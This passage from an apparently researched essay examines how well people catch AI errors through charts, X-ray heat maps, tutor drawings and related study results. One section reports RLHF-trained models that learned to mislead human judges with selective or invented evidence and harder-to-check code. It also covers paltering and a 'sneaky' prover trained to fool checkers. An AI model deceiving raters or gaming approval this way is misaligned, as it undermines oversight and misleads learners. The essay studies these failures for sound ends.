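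ChatGPT produced 178 charts. The researchers judged 22 unusable and another 20 barely usable. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws, such as missing units or an axis that didn't start at zero. ChatGPT didn't identify any of the 42 worst charts as faulty, though it often suggested optional improvements.

Participants nevertheless rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Eight linked their trust to how clear the charts looked. One called the charts "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each. Several participants said they were sceptical of ChatGPT, but the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data in all 60 sessions.

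Participants wrote down 11 false conclusions, 10 of them from charts with design problems. They hadn't copied any of the 11 from ChatGPT, so people can misread a poor chart without misleading text beside it.

A chart can also mislead without any visible flaw. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had used yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other. For example, if studios made 200 films in one year at an average cost of $30 million and 100 films in a later year at an average of $50 million, the average would rise by two thirds while the total would fall from $6 billion to $5 billion. Either line could be accurate and easy to read but still be the wrong one for the user's question.

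Lee and colleagues also had no comparison group, so they can't say whether people would have been more careful with a table of numbers. But their results do show that novices can't reliably judge whether a chart is right by how clear it looks.

### Heat maps that made text less misleading

Some visual aids have helped people resist wrong advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with the help of an AI. All had learned to read X-rays, but most were not specialists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a text explanation, 20 with a heat map and 20 with both.

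The researchers made the heat maps with a common method called Grad-CAM. The AI divides the X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid and measures how strongly each of 1,024 visual features appears in each square. Grad-CAM then estimates how much the score for pneumonia would rise if each feature were stronger, and uses that as the feature's weight. The heat in a square is

heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄)

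where A is the strength of each feature in that square and w is its weight. The result is a coarse map of where the evidence for pneumonia came from. It doesn't show what that evidence was.

Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with both text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

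Yet people liked the text best and ranked heat maps last, below no explanation at all. On average, they thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although its advice was equally accurate in every condition.

This may be partly because of how the researchers produced the explanations. The AI wrote its text after choosing a finding, and it had learned to write from real radiology reports, so it could make a fluent, professional-sounding case for a wrong finding. The heat map came from the calculation behind the finding, so a bad calculation could produce a map that looked strange.

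### When the explanation is better than the advice

Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues used these ratings to split the explanations into a better half and a worse half. Each half can be split again by whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| Case | AI's advice | Explanation | Example from the study |
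| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing | Wrong | Worse half | The AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and poor explanations helped people reject it |
| Confusing | Right | Worse half | The AI correctly found signs of inhaled food or fluid, but poor explanations made people less accurate |
| Misleading | Wrong | Better half | The AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and good explanations led people to agree |
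| Convincing | Right | Better half | The AI correctly found pneumonia, and good explanations helped people accept it |

In the misleading case, the explanation is mostly correct but the advice is wrong. For example, a text might accurately describe a cloudy patch in the lung but blame it on bleeding when the cause is an infection. The earlier graph of 2 sin x can mislead in the same way, since both lobes are in the right place but the integral isn't their total area.

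In misleading cases, people with text explanations agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than people with no explanation. In confusing cases, where the AI gave good advice but explained it poorly, this willingness to agree made people with text explanations 6.6 points more accurate than people with heat maps.

Explanations helped most in the revealing and convincing cases, where their quality matched that of the advice. People judged about 84% of these cases correctly with both text and a heat map, about 79% with a heat map alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

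Some of these differences were no longer statistically significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heat maps in the revealing and convincing cases remained significant. The researchers chose X-rays to cover a good range of explanation quality, so the four cases may occur in different proportions in a real hospital.

### When clinicians ignored an obvious warning

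A strange-looking heat map is only useful if people recognise that something is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants used written descriptions, test results and X-rays to judge whether each patient with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

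The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without heat maps. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

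| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The heat maps improved accuracy with the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly didn't undo the harm.

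Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these explanations to be obvious, with the AI focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. They would have needed to know that a bright spine meant the AI was basing its prediction on the spine, and that this was a reason to distrust it.

One possible reason heat maps seemed more useful in the study by Kayser and colleagues is that they asked participants, after every X-ray, how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right, partly to make them engage with the explanations. They also compared heat maps mainly with text that increased overreliance, which made it easier for the heat maps to look good, while Jabbour and colleagues compared them with the prediction alone.

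Other studies of heat maps in medicine have also had mixed results. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had heat maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase wasn't statistically significant.

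### Are misleading pictures more persuasive than misleading text?

Kayser and colleagues found that text misled people more than pictures did, but other studies have had different results. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than mistakes in text. Wrong pictures and wrong text together could doubly mislead people. People were more likely to question the AI when the picture and the text conflicted.

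Tutors that draw from their own finished solutions are a concern because their pictures usually contain the same mistakes as their text.

Which format misleads people most may also depend on their experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared text explanations with bar charts in cases where a wrong AI suggestion differed from a person's first choice. Text misled people with no AI experience the most, and they switched to the wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. Bar charts misled people with experience the most, and they switched 59.0% of the time with a chart and 36.9% with text. The researchers didn't test this pattern statistically, so it is a weak basis for choosing one format over the other.

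Other experiments have found little benefit from either format. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither text nor visual explanations made people significantly better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four increasingly detailed displays of AI advice based on several kinds of data. People followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the simplest display and 66.9% with the most detailed.

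This apparent improvement came from people following the AI more often. The richer displays didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, and that people overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. Someone who followed every suggestion would therefore have scored higher than the average with any of the displays.

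### Does the aid look different when the answer is wrong?

The most misleading aids tended to look as good beside a wrong answer as beside a correct one, while the more useful ones sometimes looked wrong when the answer was wrong.

| Aid | How it looks when the answer is wrong | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted facts | As colourful as before, even if the calculation is wrong | People rejected fewer wrong answers |
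| LinkQ's state diagram | The same as before | People said it increased their trust |
| ChatGPT's charts | Often clear to a novice | People rarely checked the data |
| Text about X-rays | Usually fluent | People followed more wrong advice than with heat maps |
| Heat maps of X-rays | Sometimes bright in implausible places | People resisted wrong advice better than with text, but not reliably better than with no explanation |

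Only some of these comparisons come from controlled experiments, and the aids also differ in other ways. But the pattern would explain why text and heat maps worked best together when their quality matched that of the advice. It also fits Palod and colleagues' finding that confusing reasoning traces mostly accompanied wrong answers.

Better drawings could make errors harder to catch if the answers don't improve as well. Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a student accepts an answer whenever the drawing looks right. The tutor's current drawings look right for 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so the student accepts 810 correct answers and rejects 50 wrong ones, making 860 right judgements. After the developer improves the drawings, they look right for 98% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. The student now makes 902 right judgements but catches only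 20 of the 100 errors, down from 50.

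## What happens when the checker knows less than the AI?

The doctors and database specialists in the last section knew their subjects and still accepted some wrong answers. Students are usually less able to spot mistakes, because they tend to ask a tutor about problems they can't solve themselves. They seem to notice many more errors when someone has asked them to look.

### Asked to judge, or left to notice

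In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave 38 engineering students at Duke University four questions on mechanics and electricity, each with a short solution by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two of the solutions were wrong. The students rejected wrong solutions 70 times out of 76 (92%), but they rejected correct ones 16 times out of 76 (21%). That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2 and a response bias (c) of about −0.3, which is a slight leaning towards rejection.

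These students had several advantages. The questions came from tests of basic concepts, and every student had taken or was taking a relevant course. The survey also asked them how well they could detect AI errors before asking them to judge each solution. Asking GPT-5.1 again would have helped them less, because on each of the two questions it got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer most of the time.

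Students who used AI more often tended to make more mistakes (the correlation between AI use and correct judgements was −0.36). But 16 of the 22 mistakes in the study were rejections of correct solutions, so the correlation doesn't show that frequent users were more gullible.

Learners did far worse when they had to notice errors unprompted. In Li, Song and colleagues (2025), *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 177 people studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors. The learners had an online textbook and a search engine, and they were offered a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under each response. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, and that those who encountered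 errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so the true detection rate could be higher than 15%. The practice scores suggest that most learners did not notice, or at least did not find the right answer elsewhere.

Some of these learners checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is a poor test for anyone new to a subject. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners with less prior knowledge lost more on the practice problems, and people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. That last result is hard to reconcile with the Duke study, where frequent AI users did worse, and the reason for the difference isn't clear from either study.

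The same team then tried changing the chatbot in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). Learners detected more logical errors when the chatbot wrote less, although they didn't consult other resources any more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Adding a drawing to an already long explanation gives the student more to look at, so it may be worth removing some text at the same time.

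### Where expertise failed to protect

Knowledge of the subject helps. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners feedback on math problems, some of it wrong. Those who knew more at the start were better at rating the wrong feedback as inaccurate. But people with professional training haven't always been better at judging an AI's advice.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment on tutors' praise, for example, the trained tutors rejected about 30% of the wrong AI advice and the other participants about 20%, averaged over the four displays that included advice. Judging from the overall scores, the tutors also rejected about 18% of the correct advice, compared with 11% for the others. Both groups therefore had a d′ of about 0.4, which means the tutors were more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad.

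Perhaps the tutors weren't experts at this particular task, since a job title is a weak measure of whether someone can check a given answer. Without AI advice, they judged 69.6% of the messages correctly, compared with 71.4% for the other participants, and everyone had just read the same guidelines on effective praise.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

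Across six cases, physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those three.

All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. It does show that physicians with general training in AI were still very prone to error. LinkQ's expert users had a related weakness, since they tended to trust an answer once they had approved the query behind it.

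### Fewer errors, harder to find

The checker's job can change as models improve. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe two exams in a Georgia Tech course on electric power in which students had to find and correct the errors in a ChatGPT solution. In 2023 the solution came from GPT-4 and contained nearly a dozen significant errors, including a value a thousand times too large. Of 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors. In 2025 the solution came from a newer model, o1, and contained three errors. Of 30 students, 11 found all three and 7 found none.

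The problems and students differed between the two years, so the model may not explain the whole decline. But the main error in 2025 was also much subtler. The task was to design a circuit for a load whose demand for *reactive power* (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) varies between −36 and 60 units. Each position of the circuit's switch cancels the demand exactly at one value. At other values, the leftover demand is the distance to the cancelled value. The designer wants the largest leftover to be as small as possible.

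The o1 solution cancelled the demand at the two ends of the range, −36 and 60. The worst case is then in the middle, at 12, where 48 units are left over. Cancelling at −12 and 36 is better because every demand in the range is within 24 units of one of those values.

The arithmetic behind o1's design was mostly correct, and matching the extremes sounds sensible. One student solved the problem before reading the solution and got the same wrong answer, so working independently gave the student a reason to trust the error. The student didn't know what to do next.

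Talkington and Molzahn plotted the leftover for both designs. With o1's design, it has one peak of 48 in the middle, while with the better design it never rises above 24. Seeing the two graphs together makes the mistake plain. A tutor that had chosen o1's design would probably draw only the graph for that design. The graph would be accurate, but the student would have to imagine moving the two zero points inwards.

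OpenAI's next model, o3, solved both years' circuit-design problems essentially correctly, so a class that had learned to catch o1's mistake would have needed a new exercise within months.

### Can people learn to check?

Teachers sometimes hand out wrong solutions, which researchers call *erroneous worked examples*, so that students can find and explain the mistakes. Booth and colleagues compared correct and incorrect examples in algebra in 2013. In such an exercise, the student usually knows that there is a mistake, and the teacher knows where it is. Someone using an AI tutor at home doesn't know whether the solution contains a mistake or where it would be.

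Steinbach and colleagues came close to testing what happens without that warning. Three groups of learners received feedback on 12 math problems that was always right, always wrong or wrong half the time, and a fourth group received none. All four took the same test before and after the lessons. The groups whose feedback was always right or always wrong improved significantly more than the group without feedback, but the group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not.

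Learners who received only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems than those who received no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the learners given wrong feedback noticed the errors, which made them think harder. If so, a tutor that is occasionally wrong may be worse at teaching students to check answers than one that is obviously unreliable, because it gives them little reason to start checking.

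Some courses have made checking AI solutions part of the homework. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, by Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, studied 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. For half of the course, each student replaced one exercise in every homework assignment with asking ChatGPT-4o for a solution and evaluating it. One group did this before the midterm exam and the other did it after.

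The groups scored 60.7 and 61.8 out of 101 on the midterm, and 58.2 and 59.1 out of 113 on the final exam. Neither difference was significant. The midterm is the fairer comparison because both groups had done both kinds of exercise by the final. But the evaluating group had evaluated only about three solutions by the midterm, and the exam question most closely related to that practice was so hard that the median score was zero in both groups. A little evaluation did no detectable harm to grades, but we can't tell from this study whether more would make students better at catching errors.

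*Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) examines how 24 groups of physics students critiqued a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a problem about a small ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. Beforehand, 15 of the groups spent about half an hour solving a simpler problem. The other nine spent that time critiquing an AI's solution to it, guided by 15 questions on matters such as whether the solution used the right principles and whether its steps followed from one another.

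Many of the groups that had practised solving accepted the AI's work because it looked polished, and several others rejected it because of their own misconceptions. The groups that had practised critiquing raised the same objections as the experts more often. Several noticed, for example, that the problem called for a graph with calculated values, but that the AI had skipped the calculation and only roughly described the curve.

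The comparison is exploratory. Whole lab sections, not individual students, received one kind of practice or the other, and Borse and colleagues describe patterns instead of counting errors caught. The objections were mostly about things the solution left out or didn't define. Students in the earlier diagram experiments were also better at noticing gaps than wrong entries, so we don't know if the same half hour would help with a solution that is complete but wrong.

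This kind of practice may make students careful before they are competent. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) asked 20 trainee physics teachers to write down how they would judge a solution, attempt a problem about the electric field of a charged rod, and then read an AI's solution to it. All 20 AI solutions were correct, but nobody accepted one at first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting but wanted to check something first, and four did not accept.

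Their reasons differed. The eight who had at least partly solved the problem checked signs, units and assumptions. The other 12 mainly couldn't follow the integrals. One explained, "I do not know whether they are correct." That is a good reason to ask for help, but a student in this position would have been just as unsure about a wrong solution.

Diagrams played only a small part in these studies. The trainee teachers listed the diagram as one thing they would examine, and some of the physics groups chose the AI's graph as something to verify. The Purdue materials don't mention diagrams. None of these studies taught students to use a drawing to find errors in someone else's work, which is a different purpose from that of the learner drawing described earlier.

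One of the Purdue exercises shows what such a lesson could look like. The task is to join pieces of roller coaster so that the track never goes below ground. The AI's algorithm uses only each piece's net change in height and ignores dips along the way. Suppose a piece starts at a height of 1, goes down two steps and then up three. It ends at 2, so the algorithm accepts it, although the track passes through −1. A student who sketched the whole piece would see it go underground, but the error wouldn't show in a drawing of only the heights where pieces join, which are all the algorithm uses.

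### What training on approval rewards

So far the model has been making mistakes without any pressure to hide them, but developers can create that pressure by accident. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second predicts will be rated highly. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, their ratings will reward something other than correctness.

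The error detection rate H and the false alarm rate F make this more exact. Suppose that a share p of a model's solutions is correct. A rater approves a share 1 − F of the correct solutions and 1 − H of the wrong ones, so the total share approved is

A = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − H)

If the model becomes more accurate and p rises by a small amount Δp, approval rises by Δp × (H − F). For a rater with H = 0.6 and F = 0.2, ten more correct solutions per hundred lead to four more approvals. For a weaker rater with H = 0.3 and the same F, they lead to only one more. If H equals F, greater accuracy does not change the approval rate.

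Making wrong solutions more convincing raises approval with either rater. If half of the solutions are wrong and H, the share of wrong solutions a rater rejects, falls by 0.1, the rater approves five more solutions per hundred. The less the raters know, the more the training favours persuasion over accuracy.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can happen in practice. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two versions of the reward, one based on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they imitated a hurried checker by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes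 for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | Up 18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

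After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though the outputs were hardly more correct. With the first reward, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time on questions with two possible answers.

Although the researchers hadn't asked for deception, the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. The judges' time limits probably made wrong answers harder to catch, but students checking homework are often in a hurry too.

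These models are now old and were small even then. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements.

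### Training for solutions that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids the raters' weaknesses but can make its solutions harder for people to judge in limited time. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* when they trained OpenAI models this way on grade-school math. To keep the solutions *legible*, meaning clear and easy to check, they had two models play a game over several rounds.

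1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions of both kinds, and the next round begins.

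As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though only the small verifier had taken part in the game. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the method also produces a model that is good at fooling people.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the legible model at about 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. They avoided this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the answer. With much weaker models, the solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with its translator, while a version of the older method scored 22.3%.

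Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The translation also may not be faithful, since it has to reach the solver's answer but doesn't have to follow the solver's steps. In this way it resembles the illustrations that a tutor draws from a finished solution.

Both methods require the right answers during training. Having those answers keeps the reward for accuracy from shrinking when the checker is weak, but they are hard to get for problems that nobody has solved.

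### What if the reward were for drawings?

None of these experiments used drawings, so extending them to visual aids is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If a developer trained a tutor on students' ratings of its pictures, the formula for approval would still apply, with H and F describing students who had seen a picture. Earlier sections described several cases where people preferred an aid that didn't help them find errors, and training on their ratings would produce more aids like these.

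Students who didn't know the trick in the false proof that every triangle is isosceles would probably rate the misleading sketch above the accurate one. An accurate sketch can also mislead, as a visual form of paltering, such as when the correct graph of 2 sin x appears beside the wrong answer of 8.

Training for legible drawings might work better, but only if a small verifier reads pictures roughly as people do. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people even in text, and it is less certain to carry over with pictures. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) found that chatbots' remaining mistakes on a physics test came mostly from misreading the figures, and that their errors clustered on a single wrong option where students' errors were spread out. A drawing that is clear to a small verifier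 might still confuse a student, or the reverse.

The gap between models and checkers has also widened since most of these experiments. The strongest models now solve problems that most people couldn't check even with unlimited time. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note that verifying AI solutions is often difficult even for experts in the field. They consider it plausible, though not yet confirmed, that solutions become less legible to people as problems get harder. They point out that most research measures only whether a judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real flaw.

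On harder problems, a drawing may show less of what a checker needs. A triangle with three labelled sides contains everything needed to work out how high the ladder reaches. The o1 solution to the circuit problem, by contrast, claimed that its design was the best possible. An accurate graph of that design could confirm the peak of 48, but it couldn't show whether another design was better.

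## Which drawings help a checker, and how could that be tested?

If o1's graph had a slider for each of the two values that the circuit cancels, a student who knew no theory of reactive power could see at once that o1's design wasn't the best possible. Moving each slider inwards by 10 would lower the peak from 48 to 38.

### Compute the drawing from the question

The same idea works for the 5-metre ladder. A program takes the ladder's length from the question, draws the wall and the ground, and lets the student drag the ladder's foot. If the foot is x metres from the wall, the top is √(25 − x²) metres up. The tutor that added the squares would get √(25 + x²) instead.

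| Distance from foot to wall | Height in the drawing | Height by the tutor's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 metres | 5.0 metres | 5.0 metres |
| 3 metres | 4.0 metres | 5.8 metres |
| 4 metres | 3.0 metres | 6.4 metres |
| 5 metres | 0 metres | 7.1 metres |

When the student pulls the foot of the ladder away from the wall, the top slides down, but by the tutor's method it would rise. A measuring tool would also catch smaller mistakes, such as an answer of 4.1 metres.

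No known experiment has tested whether adjustable drawings help people catch an AI's mistakes, but some evidence supports the idea indirectly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. Dragging a point in a drawing is usually less work than redoing the algebra. It might also help people find the distant counterexamples participants tended to miss in the experiments by Hamami and colleagues.

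The program still needs correct facts. If the student entered the lengths, the tutor's misreading would stay out of the drawing, but the student might also put the 5 on the wrong side. Many problems also have nothing useful to draw.

A drawing that a student can measure also gives away the answer. That is fine for catching a mistake, but a student who reads 4 metres off the screen hasn't practised using Pythagoras' theorem. The tutor could hide the measurement until the student has predicted it.

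### Ask for an answer or a sketch first

Asking for a prediction is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a step added to make people think when they decide. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether such steps could reduce overreliance on AI.

In one study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to press a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them to appear, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

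| Condition | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI gave wrong advice, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people who never saw the AI did much better still. Overall, forcing made no difference. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so some of them may have rejected good advice.

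People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system more. Forcing helped everyone find the ingredient, but it significantly improved the full decision, including the choice of replacement, only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

A more recent experiment is closer to education. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom situations and asked them to choose a teaching plan for each and a reason for that plan. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. One described a quiet student as not engaged, although the student took notes and finished the work.

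One group of 80 answered before seeing each recommendation, and another group of 80 saw the recommendation first. With misleading advice, the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason were 1.9 times as high in the group that answered first, which would raise a score of 40% to about 56%. With good advice, the odds were 18% lower in the group that answered first. This difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with odds 40% lower.

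Yan suggests that answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's advice, but may also make them reluctant to change their minds. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry.

A tutor could ask students for a sketch before showing its solution. The experiments on comparing drawings suggest that students would mostly notice superficial differences, so the tutor should probably ask something specific, such as which side of the triangle is 5 metres long. This takes time, and a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings might remove it.

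### Show the case against the answer

A tutor usually explains why its answer is right. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one group read an argument for each answer, and another read arguments both for and against it. An AI wrote the arguments after a different model had produced the answers.

| What people saw | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted correct answers | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
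| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Argument for | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The one-sided and two-sided explanations both seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided explanation also made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, while the two-sided one barely changed this. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in how many they accepted have a standard error of about 7 percentage points and could be due to chance.

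An argument against a correct answer can also mislead. People who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 61.5% of answers correctly with arguments on both sides and 80.0% with the answer alone. These percentages probably rest on few judgements, since Palod and colleagues chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. Showing both arguments seemed to help most when people thought they might solve the problem with more time. They judged 64.0% of answers correctly with both arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone.

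Drawings could present two sides of a question as well. For the ladder, the tutor could show one triangle with the 5 on the wall and another with the 5 on the ladder, then ask which fits the question. For the false proof about isosceles triangles, it could show one figure with the point F inside the triangle and another with F outside it. The student would only have to choose between the two figures, instead of having to think of the second one.

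Getting the tutor to draw the right alternative is difficult, because a model that has missed the correct reading may draw two wrong triangles. Developers could have it solve the problem several times and draw each different reading it produces, though this won't help if it makes the same mistake every time.

### Link each part of the drawing to its source

A misplaced length would be easier to trace if a student could click on the 5 in a diagram and see the words "a 5-metre ladder" light up in the question. The experiment by Irons and colleagues, described earlier, offers some evidence for giving people the source. One group saw the full article, another saw an AI's explanation, and a third saw three paragraphs from the article that a search program had matched to the answer. These detection and false alarm rates are calculated from the group averages.

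| What people saw | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Average time for a correct judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three source paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People caught about twice as many errors with the source paragraphs as with the explanation. The paragraphs made people less inclined to accept an answer, but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, since d′ was between about 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups.

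The comparison also put the explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer but instructed that AI to justify the answer. A tutor that explains its own work isn't presented as an independent checker, so students might trust it less.

Source paragraphs can leave out something important. On questions that required a list or summary, people were somewhat less accurate with the paragraphs than with the full article, though the difference could be due to chance.

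*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) lets people use the sources directly to check the work of web agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on websites. It picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one task, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park. A user could see the wrong location and correct it on the same page.

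Fourteen people each checked eight tasks, half with this system and half with ordinary links. The system cut the average time for tasks they got right from 168 to 130 seconds. When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer 19 out of 28 times with the system and 17 out of 28 without it, a difference too small to be good evidence of an improvement. Their confidence rose significantly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants accepted an answer after checking only that the agent had taken the steps they expected.

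*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) shows users evidence before it answers their questions about food and health. It draws on a database of facts extracted from scientific papers. The evidence includes a summary and a graph that connects foods to chemicals and chemicals to diseases. For many of these connections, the user can open the source sentence. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box confirming that they have reviewed the evidence.

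One food scientist doubted the claim in the graph that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The source described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries. The scientist also found that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease" instead of heart disease in general.

Only six people took part in this test. One found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The researchers say their results don't establish that the system improves checking. They also point out that users can't notice missing information if the system hasn't retrieved it and they don't already know it.

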